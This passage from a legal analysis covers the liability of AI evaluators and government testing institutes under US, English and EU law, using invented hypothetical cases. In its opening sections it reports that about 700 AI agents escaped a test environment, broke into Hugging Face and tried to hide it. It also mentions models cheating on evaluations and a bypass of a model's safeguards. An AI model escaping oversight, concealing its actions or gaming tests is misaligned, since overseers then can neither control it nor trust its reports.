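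### Whom claimants have sued so far

A nonprofit is already using AB 316 against a developer. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its AI agents. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. LASST's founder says in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) that Hugging Face had indicated it would not take legal action.

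California's own suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unidentified "Does", but it names no evaluator. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that "Does" are parties whom the state may name later, so the state could still add an evaluator. The complaint, however, blames OpenAI's own choices. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman says the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

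The state has a much shorter causal chain to prove than the hospital patients do. OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and controlled the environment from which the agents escaped, so nobody has to work out what it would have done with a different report. The remedies also suit a developer better than an evaluator. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up profits, and it seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. An evaluator has few such profits to give up and does not control the developer's research.

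Four nonprofits sued AI companies on 12 November, again without naming an evaluator. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names companies in the Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX groups. Evaluators have so far supplied evidence about the attack instead. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote reports on how some 700 agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done.

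A Canadian suit is closer to the hospital case because it concerns a crime by someone other than the defendant. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The province may have to show what the police would have done with a report and whether that would have prevented the shooting. A claimant suing an evaluator would face similar questions, and also whether the developer would have listened to the evaluator.

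## Suing a government institute that evaluates models

Anyone who sues a government institute over a wrong finding also faces sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue a government only where it has consented. The US government has consented to many negligence claims but not to claims over false statements, which rules out most complaints a developer would have. The UK government has much less immunity, but English courts often hold that its inspectors owed the claimant no duty of care. The EU pays damages only for serious breaches of law.

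### The institutes and their powers

CAISI, the US institute, is part of the Department of Commerce. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the institute in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Neither federal officials nor AI companies currently have to follow its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June.

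AISI, its UK counterpart, has no direct regulatory powers either. The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model under the AI Act. The Commission can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. None of the three institutes is a separate legal person, so the defendant would be the United States, AISI's parent department or the EU.

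In the US, the official who comes closest to ruling on a threshold is the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who works outside the government's evaluation institute. President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the director responsible for deciding when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is classified. Developers take part voluntarily, and may give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing and gives nobody enforceable rights against the government.

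### The Federal Tort Claims Act

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for injury, death or loss of property that federal employees negligently cause while doing their jobs. The government is liable only if a private person would be liable under the law of the place where the negligence occurred. The patients in the hospital case would therefore still need section 324A or a similar state rule.

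Claimants must first file a claim with the agency, normally within two years. They can go to court once the agency denies the claim or has taken more than six months to decide. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The employees who ran the test are personally immune if they were doing their jobs.

The act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to every injury suffered abroad, even if the negligence happened in the US. If CAISI wrongly cleared a model and a criminal used it against a hospital in Toronto, the patients could not sue under the act.

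### Policy judgments and mandatory procedures

The government keeps its immunity for any "discretionary function", even if an employee abused that discretion. The exception's wording does little to clarify its scope (Cass, 1987), so most of the law comes from a few Supreme Court cases.

*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 that killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The claimants alleged that the bin for used towels broke a fire safety rule and that the government should not have certified the aircraft. There was no evidence that an inspector had ever looked at the bin. Manufacturers did most of the testing, and the agency, which had fewer than 400 engineers, made spot checks. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, held that the discretionary function exception protected both the decision to use spot checks and the way staff applied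 them to particular aircraft, because staff had to weigh their confidence in the manufacturer against safety and limited resources. Rice (1985), in *United States v. Varig*, complained that the decision further confused the law on negligent inspection.

Four years later the Court made clear that regulators are not immune for everything they do. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took an oral polio vaccine in 1979, and he caught polio within a month. His family alleged that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data and that another had knowingly approved a lot that failed safety standards. Justice Marshall (1988), in *Berkovitz et al. v. United States*, set out a test with two steps:

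1. The court asks whether the employee had a choice. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action, the exception does not apply.
2. If the employee had a choice, the court asks whether it involved the kind of judgment, based on public policy, that Congress meant to protect.

The agency had to obtain the data, so that claim could proceed. The Court left open what happens when an agency checks a product against the standards but reaches the wrong answer. The family argued that the standards were objective and scientific, while the government argued that applying them required considerable policy judgment.

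A wrong threshold finding raises this question, and later decisions mostly favour claimants. In *In re Sabin Oral Polio Vaccine Products Liability Litigation* (1993), the Fourth Circuit held that the discretionary function exception did not shield the government from liability for approving vaccine that failed the required test for nerve damage. Interpreting the results took scientific judgment, but the regulation left no room for a policy choice. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Whisnant v. United States* (2005), where a worker blamed the government for toxic mould in a shop on a naval base.

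*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) favours the government. Federal regulators had been closely involved in running a Texas savings association, which became insolvent. Its former chairman sued for $100 million, arguing that the discretionary function exception covered high-level planning but not daily management. The Supreme Court rejected that distinction and asked whether the decision was of a kind open to policy analysis, regardless of what the official was actually thinking. The Court said the exception would not protect an official who drives carelessly on government business, because driving involves choices but no regulatory policy.

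Under these cases, whether the government is immune from suit over a false clearance could depend on how CAISI made the mistake. *Varig* protects a decision to test each model for three days so that staff can cover more models. The government loses that protection under *Berkovitz* if CAISI's protocol required ten attempts at each task and staff made one. The discretionary function exception probably would not cover a script that miscounts failed intrusions either, because that error is more like careless driving than a policy choice.

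Claimants may struggle to identify a mandatory procedure. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. The NSA's benchmark is classified, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege if a claimant demanded it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch errors. An expert hired by a claimant would also have trouble finding those errors.

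The exception also discourages agencies from writing good protocols. An institute that requires ten attempts can lose its immunity when staff make only one, while an institute that tells staff to use their judgment about resources probably keeps it.

### Claims over false statements

A separate exception bars claims against the government that arise out of misrepresentation, deceit, libel, slander or interference with contract rights, and it defeats the delay case.

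In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple paid $24,000 for a house in Virginia after a federal agency appraised it. The inspector had carelessly missed serious defects, and cracks soon appeared. The Supreme Court held that the misrepresentation exception covers careless misstatements as well as lies. The couple could not avoid the exception by suing over the inspection instead of the appraisal, because the inspection cost them money only through their reliance on the appraisal.

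The developer in the delay case also lost money because it relied on a false report, so it cannot recover its $300 million from the United States, however obvious the scoring error was. The exception also bars defamation claims, and in *Art Metal-U.S.A. v. United States* (1985) the D.C. Circuit extended it to claims for injurious falsehood and lost business prospects.

A contract claim avoids these exceptions because it falls under a different statute, the Tucker Act. If CAISI had promised in writing to use a particular scoring method, the developer could sue for breach in the Court of Federal Claims. However, government research agreements commonly disclaim any warranty about results, and a developer that trades free access for free testing has little bargaining power to remove that clause.

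The patients in the hospital case would rely on *Block v. Neal* (1983). Onilea Neal had borrowed money from a federal agency to build a house. The agency's staff inspected and approved the work, but the house was badly built. The Supreme Court let her sue for negligent supervision because the agency had allegedly undertaken to make sure the builder followed the plans. She could prove that claim without showing she had relied on anything the agency told her.

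The patients did not rely on the clearance either. Their best argument against a private evaluator is that the developer relied on the report, but that argument makes a false statement essential to their case. The government would say that this brings the claim back within the exception. *Block* helps the patients more if they argue instead that CAISI took over the developer's own duty to test, but they then need evidence that the developer really left the testing to CAISI.

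In the *Varig* litigation, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that similar claims arose from careless inspection, not from a misstatement in the certificate. The Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds without ruling on that point. Courts also disagree about how far the misrepresentation exception applies to physical injury. The patients' claim against the United States is therefore arguable, but much weaker than the same claim against a private evaluator.

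None of this protects the government if a model breaks out of a CAISI test and damages a company's network, because the company's loss does not depend on a statement. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a vessel ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse light failed. The Court let the claim proceed, and later explained that deciding to run a lighthouse is a policy choice but keeping the light working is not. Similarly, CAISI may be immune for deciding to test a dangerous model, but not for mistakenly leaving the test environment connected to the internet.

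### Challenging the decision itself

A company that cannot get damages may still ask a court to set a government decision aside, because the Administrative Procedure Act allows claims for remedies other than money. The events of June 2026 show that such a suit may achieve little.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and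 other public models shared. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, but Transformer found that its results had little influence.

If Anthropic was right, this was a wrongful crossing that took legal effect immediately. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days. An 18-day suspension would cost the invented developer about $60 million, at $3.3 million a day.

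Before the order ended, a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge to vacate it. The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It had a serious argument. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether letting someone send prompts to a model "releases" its technology, as the export rules require. The department had also cited a rule about military intelligence without explaining which military use it feared.

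But Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. Legion might have had no choice, because courts generally stop reviewing a decision that no longer has any effect. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over export licences as moot after the State Department ended its policy of refusing them. A damages claim would have survived the end of the order, but Legion would have faced the exceptions for discretionary functions and interference with contract rights.

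Courts also review export decisions unusually lightly. According to the National Academies, the 1979 export statute exempted the Commerce Department from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The 2018 statute has a similar exemption. Claimants can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but not simply that they misjudged the evidence. A complaint about procedure may also fail. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and that the law did not require them to.

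A developer probably could not get a court to review a CAISI finding that its model had crossed a threshold, because courts review only final agency actions that have legal consequences. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), tobacco companies challenged a report in which the Environmental Protection Agency had classified second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. A trial judge found serious faults in the agency's work, but the Fourth Circuit threw out the case because the report itself imposed no legal obligation, even though it influenced others. Under the same reasoning, the developer would probably have to wait for another official to act on the finding, and then challenge that official's decision.

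### Public inspectors in England

The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes the UK government liable for its employees' torts in much the same way as a private employer. The Act has no general exceptions for discretionary functions or misrepresentation. A claimant could therefore sue the department AISI belongs to, and the dispute would mostly be about whether AISI's staff owed the claimant a duty of care.

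Two Court of Appeal decisions concern overly strict safety advice. In *Welton v North Cornwall District Council* (1996), a council's food safety officer told the owners of a guest house to carry out extensive building work or face closure. Most of the work was unnecessary, and the owners recovered its cost. The court held that the officer had gone beyond enforcing the law and had assumed responsibility for his detailed instructions.

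In *Harris v Evans* (1998), a health and safety inspector advised councils not to allow bungee jumping from a mobile crane without further certification, which damaged the operator's business. The court held that the inspector owed the operator no duty of care, so he was not liable even if his advice was careless. The legislation had its own appeal procedure, and the court feared that liability would make inspectors too cautious about protecting the public. It read *Welton* narrowly and suggested that an inspector might be liable if his requirements created a new danger.

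The delay case is closer to *Harris*, since AISI would have reported a danger rather than told the developer how to rebuild its model. But part of the reasoning in *Harris* does not apply, because no statute lets a developer appeal against an AISI finding. A developer might also show that AISI had taken responsibility for the accuracy of a private report. AISI could rely on a disclaimer, but it would have to be reasonable, because the Unfair Contract Terms Act treats a government department's activities as a business. The developer's claim will probably fail, but it has a better chance than the same claim in the US.

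In *Reeman v Department of Transport* (1997), a government surveyor made careless errors when he calculated a fishing boat's stability, and the department certified the boat. A couple later bought it, then discovered that it failed the stability standard and was practically worthless. The Court of Appeal rejected their claim because the certificate existed to keep people safe at sea, not to protect a buyer's money. A bank that bought access to a model after AISI cleared it would face the same objection if it sued.

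The hospital's patients are closer to the people the clearance was meant to protect. *Perrett v Collins*, the kit aircraft case, shows that an inspector can owe a duty of care to people injured through the inspector's carelessness. The patients' claim would still be difficult because AISI cannot forbid a release, and English law seldom makes public bodies liable for failing to protect people from a danger those bodies did not create.

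The UK Supreme Court described an exception in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). A driver skidded on ice and warned other motorists until the police arrived. The officers cleared the debris, removed their warning sign and left, and a later skid killed another driver. The court held that the police owed him no duty because they had not made the road more dangerous. But it accepted that a public body can owe a duty if it knows, or should know, that its actions have led somebody else to stop protecting people. The patients would have a much better claim if the developer had told AISI that it was cancelling its own cyber tests because AISI was running them.

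A developer can also seek judicial review of a government decision, normally within three months. The court can quash an unlawful decision, but the developer is not entitled to damages solely because the decision was unlawful.

### Claims against the European Commission

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires the EU to compensate people for damage that its institutions or staff cause in their work. Claimants must use the EU's own courts. Under their case law, a claimant has to prove three things:

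- The institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule intended to give rights to individuals.
- The claimant suffered actual damage.
- The breach directly caused that damage.

The breach is serious enough if the institution clearly and gravely exceeded the limits of its discretion. Where it had little or no discretion, an ordinary breach may be enough. In the leading case, *Bergaderm v Commission* (2000), the Commission had restricted a substance in sun oil because of evidence that it could cause cancer. A French manufacturer went into liquidation and argued that the Commission had misjudged the science. The Court of Justice rejected the claim.

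Courts are similarly tolerant of errors in economic assessments. In *MyTravel v Commission* (2008), a holiday company sought damages after the EU's lower court annulled the European Commission's decision to block its takeover of a rival. The same court had found many errors in the Commission's analysis when it annulled the decision, but it now held that they were not serious enough for compensation. It reasoned that fear of liability could stop the Commission from doing its job properly.

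*Schneider Electric v Commission* shows that even a serious breach may lead to little compensation. Schneider had bought almost all the shares in Legrand, another electrical company, when the Commission prohibited the merger in 2001. A court annulled the prohibition a year later because the Commission had not given Schneider a fair chance to answer one of its objections to the merger. By then Schneider had agreed to sell Legrand. It claimed about €1.66 billion in damages from the Commission. In 2007 the lower court accepted that the breach was serious and awarded Schneider part of its loss on the sale. The Court of Justice overturned that award in 2009 because Schneider could have cancelled the sale after the annulment but chose to complete it. Schneider could recover only the cost of taking part in the reopened merger review.

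The delivery company UPS lost its claim for over €1.7 billion in damages for another blocked merger. The Commission had not shown UPS the final version of the statistical model behind its decision. The lower court accepted in 2022 that this was a serious breach, but held that UPS had not proved that the Commission would otherwise have approved the merger. An AI developer that never saw the AI Office's scoring method would face the same problem unless it could show that the corrected score was below the threshold.

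The developer in the delay case would have two advantages over these companies. First, counting failed intrusions as successes is a plain factual mistake, so the Commission could not easily defend it as a difficult scientific judgment. Second, if the Commission had made the developer withhold its model for 90 days, the delay would not have been the developer's own choice, whereas Schneider chose to complete its sale. The claim would be much weaker if the AI Office only published a finding and the developer postponed release voluntarily.

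A developer can separately ask the EU courts to annul a binding decision, normally within about two months, but it usually cannot challenge an evaluation done only to prepare for that decision.

The patients have a weak claim against the EU. The AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate models but does not generally require it to clear each one before release, so the office has wide discretion. The patients would also have to show that the rules on evaluation gave them individual rights. In *Peter Paul* (2004), the Court of Justice held that EU rules on banking supervision did not give depositors a right to damages when national authorities supervised banks poorly. The EU would also argue that the developer and the criminal caused the injuries, and that its evaluation was not a direct cause.

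### Likely results

These predictions assume that the claimant can prove the error and the loss, and that no contract changes the result.

| Error | United States | England | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scoring mistake leads a developer to delay release | Fails under the misrepresentation exception | Probably fails for lack of duty | Possible if a binding measure caused the delay |
| The institute limits testing to save staff time, and patients suffer injury | Fails under the discretionary function exception | Probably fails | Fails |
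| Staff skip a mandatory test, and patients suffer injury | Arguable, but the misrepresentation exception may apply | Uncertain, and stronger if the developer cancelled its own tests | Unlikely |
| A careless clearance misleads a bank that buys access | Fails under the misrepresentation exception | Probably fails under *Reeman* | Very unlikely |
| A model escapes from a careless test and damages a company's computers | Good, unless the error was a policy choice | Good | Possible |

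## Whether private contractors share the government's immunity

If CAISI paid a private firm to test a model, the firm would not share the government's sovereign immunity. But it would have a defence if the government had validly ordered the conduct that the claimant complains about. Lawyers often call this defence "derivative immunity", although the Supreme Court rejected that label in February 2026. The question barely arises in England, where the government has little immunity for a contractor to share.

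### Which evaluators can use the defence

The defence depends on who instructed the evaluator, so only an evaluator hired by the government has a straightforward claim to it.

A government that licenses or designates an evaluator gives it permission or a credential, but does not tell it which model to test or how to score the results.

An evaluator that a developer hires to satisfy a legal duty takes its instructions from the developer. The Illinois audit requirement, for example, applies to the developer and does not make the auditor an agent of the state. Federal law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, yet their auditors have no government immunity when investors sue. Evaluators under the White House Accord have an even weaker argument for immunity, because the companies voluntarily promised to hire them.

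### Valid authority and obedience

The defence goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co* (1940). The government had hired the company to build dikes in the Missouri River to improve navigation. The dikes diverted the current, which carried away about 95 acres of the Yearsleys' land. The Court held that the company was not liable because Congress had the power to authorise the project and the company had done what the government authorised. A contractor loses this protection if the authorisation was invalid or if the contractor exceeded it.

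In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held that contractors do not share the government's blanket immunity, and that a contractor has no protection if it violates both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. The Navy had approved a recruiting campaign by text message on condition that the messages went only to people who had agreed to receive them. A subcontractor of the Navy's contractor, the advertising agency Campbell-Ewald, sent one to more than 100,000 people, including Jose Gomez, who said he had never agreed.

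*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) added a related defence for military equipment. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward. The government's contract required that design. The Supreme Court held that state law must give way if it significantly conflicts with a federal policy or interest. The government itself is immune for discretionary choices of design, so the Court protected manufacturers that carry out those choices, on three conditions:

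- The government approved precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about the dangers they involved.

The Court contrasted the helicopter with an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. If state law requires a safety feature, the manufacturer can include it and still fulfil its contract, so the two obligations do not conflict and the defence does not apply.

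### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

GEO Group, a private prison company, runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. Former detainees complained that GEO made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and paid them only $1 a day for other work. GEO argued that the government had authorised these policies. The trial court found that GEO had developed them independently, and GEO tried to appeal before trial.

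In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the contractor could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it protection under *Yearsley*. The Court reasoned that *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, because it protects contractors only when they have acted lawfully. According to the Court's 2025 order accepting the case for review, *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal*, federal appeals courts had split five to three on the question. Mann, in *Court rejects ICE contractor*, doubts that the decision will do much to change how lawyers understand early appeals.

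This protection could still matter to an evaluator with $20 million in assets. If its contract clearly required what it did, the evaluator can win before trial. But if the judge finds the contract unclear, the evaluator has to pay for a full trial before it can appeal that finding, so many small organisations would settle instead.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), decided 6–3 in April, concerned the substance of the defence. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed through the contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army found that Fluor had supervised him poorly. He had borrowed tools he did not need for his job and used them to build the bomb, and on the day of the attack he went undetected for nearly an hour. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the explosion, sued Fluor for negligence.

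The Fourth Circuit had blocked the suit because Fluor was working under military command in a war zone, even though it had allegedly disobeyed the military's instructions. The Supreme Court rejected that rule. A contractor is protected only if the government ordered or authorised the conduct in question. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) explains that the decision also displaces similar rules in the D.C. and Third Circuits. The Court left *Yearsley* and *Boyle* in place and did not decide whether Fluor was liable.

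An evaluator therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that it did sensitive work for a national security agency. *Hencely* also makes *Boyle* a less reliable defence for evaluators. The Court pointed out that *Boyle* concerned the purchase of equipment, whereas Fluor, like an evaluator, provided a service. *Yearsley* avoids that difficulty because it concerned construction work.

### Two versions of a CAISI contract

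Suppose CAISI, rather than the developer, hires the evaluator in the two invented cases. One contract prescribes 40 tasks, one attempt at each, and a scoring script that CAISI supplies. The other requires the evaluator to decide, by appropriate methods, whether the model has crossed the threshold.

In the hospital case, the patients argue that a careful evaluator would have made 32 attempts at each task. Under the prescriptive contract, the evaluator has a good defence because CAISI chose the single attempt. Under the open contract, the evaluator chose it, just as the manufacturer in the Court's example chose how to build the air conditioner. The defence under the prescriptive contract depends on its requiring "exactly" one attempt. If it required "at least one", the evaluator could have made 32 without breaching it, and the patients would argue that no instruction prevented the evaluator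 from doing so.

| Mistake | Prescriptive contract | Open contract |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each task misses the capability | Good defence, unless the evaluator hid a flaw it knew about | No defence |
| The scoring script counts failed intrusions as successes | Good defence, because CAISI supplied the script | No defence if the evaluator chose the script |
| Staff run only 20 of the 40 tasks | No defence | No defence, since the evaluator chose how many to run |
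| Staff leave the test connected to the internet | No defence unless CAISI ordered the connection | No defence |

Losing the defence does not make the evaluator liable. The claimant still has to prove negligence.

The prescriptive contract has weaknesses too. Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, whereas an act of Congress authorised the work in *Yearsley*, so a claimant could argue that CAISI had no valid authority to pass on to the evaluator. That argument will probably fail because Congress has given NIST, CAISI's parent body, general powers to study and measure AI systems. Informal changes to the contract are a more practical danger. Federal procurement rules generally let only a contracting officer change a contract, so an evaluator that skips 20 tasks because a CAISI scientist told it to by email may not be protected.

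A contractor may also have difficulty proving that it followed instructions if those instructions are secret. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, warned that Fluor would blame the military and demand sensitive documents to support its case. A contractor that ran the NSA's classified benchmark might similarly need the benchmark as evidence that it had followed instructions, and the government could refuse to release it.

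In the delay case, the misrepresentation exception bars the developer's claim against the United States. Under the prescriptive contract, the developer probably cannot recover from the evaluator either. Under the open contract, it can sue the evaluator for negligent misrepresentation if the evaluator knew that the finding was meant to guide the developer. The developer would have had no such claim if CAISI's own staff had made the same mistake.

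### How discretion weakens the defence

Governments hire outside evaluators partly for their judgment. When a model behaves oddly, a good tester will change the prompts, read the reasoning text and question the scoring rule. The defence does not cover these choices because they are the evaluator's own.

For example, METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. A contractor instructed to count cheating as failure would be safest from liability if it reported only the resulting estimate. Investigating further and offering its own view would be more useful to CAISI, but the contractor would have less protection if that view was wrong.

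*Boyle*'s third condition reduces this problem, because a supplier that stays silent about a danger loses the defence. An evaluator that thinks the scoring rule is misleading should say so in writing. It could also send CAISI a detailed test plan and ask for approval, which might turn the evaluator's choices into the government's. But CAISI would have to review the plan before approving it. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about five Navy divers who died in a submarine's diving chamber, the Fifth Circuit rejected the manufacturer's defence because the Navy had signed off on the design without evaluating it.

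If CAISI needed three days to properly review and approve each change of method, five successive changes would use up half of the 30 days' early access envisaged in President Trump's June order. A sensible compromise is for the government to prescribe a core set of tests, for which the contractor has the defence, and pay for open-ended testing separately. The two would agree a limit on what the contractor owes the government for the open-ended work, but injured patients could still sue the contractor over it.

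### Ship inspectors in the EU

European courts have considered whether a private inspector can claim a foreign state's immunity. The ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* sank in the Red Sea in February 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and victims' relatives sued two companies of the Italian Rina group in Genoa, alleging that their inspection and certification of the ship had caused the sinking. The companies replied that they had acted for Panama, whose flag the ship flew, and that Italian courts therefore could not hear the case.

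In *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered only immunity from jurisdiction, which means protection from having a court hear the claim at all. It did not decide whether the companies had inspected the ship carelessly. The court held that an inspector can have this immunity only if it used public powers, meaning powers beyond those that private parties have under ordinary law. Acting on a state's behalf for a public purpose such as safety is not enough.

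The Rina companies apparently had no such powers. They were paid under a commercial contract with the shipowner, and Panama kept control over the choice and interpretation of the technical rules. If the companies withdrew a certificate, the ship could not sail, but the law imposed that penalty. The court left the final classification to the judges in Genoa, who also had to ensure that upholding immunity would not deprive the victims of access to a court.

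The companies' lack of discretion counted against them, whereas a US contractor uses its lack of discretion as a defense. If CAISI hired a French evaluator under the prescriptive contract and patients in Lyon sued it in France, the contract would help show that the evaluator had no public powers, so the French court could hear the case. The evaluator could still argue on the merits that it had followed a reasonable protocol.

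### Evaluators designated under SB 813

California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, lets a state agency designate AI auditors with demonstrated expertise as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law is not a "recommendation or endorsement by the state of any AI system or model".

This clause concerns models and does not directly address an IVO's immunity, but it weakens any argument that an IVO's clearance was really the state's decision, because California has refused in advance to endorse the model. The rest of the statute weakens that argument further, since developers do not have to hire an IVO, those that do may pay it at market rates, and applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods.

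An IVO would probably have no immunity, even if it argued that the agency approved its methods when designating it. Designation would be a judgment about the IVO's competence, not an order to run a particular test on a particular model. California law also gives public bodies and their employees immunity for many negligent safety inspections, but its definition of "employee" excludes independent contractors. An IVO could have immunity if California itself hired it and prescribed the test.

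Aviation offers a rough comparison. In *Lu Junhong v. Boeing* (2015), passengers sued Boeing after an airliner crashed at San Francisco. Federal regulators had authorised Boeing to certify some of its own compliance with safety rules, and Boeing argued that it was therefore acting under a federal officer and could move the case to federal court. The Seventh Circuit rejected that argument. The decision concerned the choice of court, not immunity, but it suggests that authority to certify does not by itself make a company part of the government.

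### Fairness to contractors and victims

The argument for protecting contractors is strongest when they had no choice. If an evaluator warns that one attempt at each task is too few and CAISI insists on it anyway, making the evaluator pay for CAISI's decision seems unfair. Contractors facing that risk would also either refuse the work or raise their prices, which would pass part of the cost to taxpayers. In *GEO Group*, Justice Alito accepted that the fear of lawsuits can make contractors timid, though he did not think this justified an immediate appeal.

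The objection is that both possible defendants may escape liability. In *Yearsley*, the Court stressed that landowners could seek compensation from the government if it had taken their property. The hospital's patients may have no equivalent claim. CAISI could argue that the single attempt was a policy choice about limited resources, which the discretionary function exception protects, and the evaluator could argue that it only followed instructions. The patients could still sue the developer, but that wouldn't help if the developer were bankrupt. In the delay case, the developer would have nobody else to sue.

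Congress has sometimes protected contractors by requiring victims to sue the government instead, as it did for the atomic weapons testing programme. This helps victims only if the government can be held liable. In *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987), the Ninth Circuit upheld the substitution of the government for the contractors, then held that the discretionary function exception barred the claims. A similar law for AI evaluators would need to waive that exception or create a compensation fund. Otherwise, the narrow defence that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Hencely* is fairer, because it at least leaves contractors answerable for their own choices.

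## Which mistake costs the evaluator more, and how that affects findings

An evaluator that expects to pay more for a wrongful crossing than for a wrongful clearance has a financial reason to clear a model when the evidence is unclear. The argument that liability law creates this bias has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A wrongful crossing harms a single company that knows what it lost, knows who made the mistake and can afford to sue.
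2. That company usually has a contract with the evaluator, so it does not have to establish a duty of care.
3. A wrongful clearance harms scattered people who may never hear of the evaluator, and who would struggle to prove that a better test would have prevented their injuries.
4. An evaluator that is unsure can therefore lower its expected liability by reporting that the model is below the threshold.

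Suppose the evaluator has finished testing and thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. A wrongful crossing has a 5% chance of costing it $10 million in damages and legal fees. A wrongful clearance has a 0.2% chance of costing it $20 million, which is everything it owns. All these figures are invented. The expected liability is:

- for declaring a crossing, 0.7 × 0.05 × $10 million = $350,000;
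- for clearing the model, 0.3 × 0.002 × $20 million = $12,000.

Declaring that this model has crossed the threshold would cost the evaluator about 29 times as much, on average, as clearing it, and would use up most of the $400,000 fee. The gap is partly because the model is probably below the threshold, but mostly because wrongly declaring a crossing costs the evaluator $500,000 on average (C), while wrongly clearing a model costs $40,000 (D). Declaring a crossing is cheaper only if the chance of a true crossing is above C / (C + D), which is 93% here. An evaluator that cared only about liability would therefore clear a model it thought was 90% likely to be above the threshold.

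### How well the premises hold

The developer can afford to sue, but it has reasons not to. A lawsuit would let the evaluator's lawyers demand the developer's internal test results, and other evaluators might refuse to work for a company that sues over an unfavorable finding. The developer may also want to sue after a wrongful clearance. If the hospital's patients win damages from the developer, it can use the same contract to argue that the evaluator tested carelessly.

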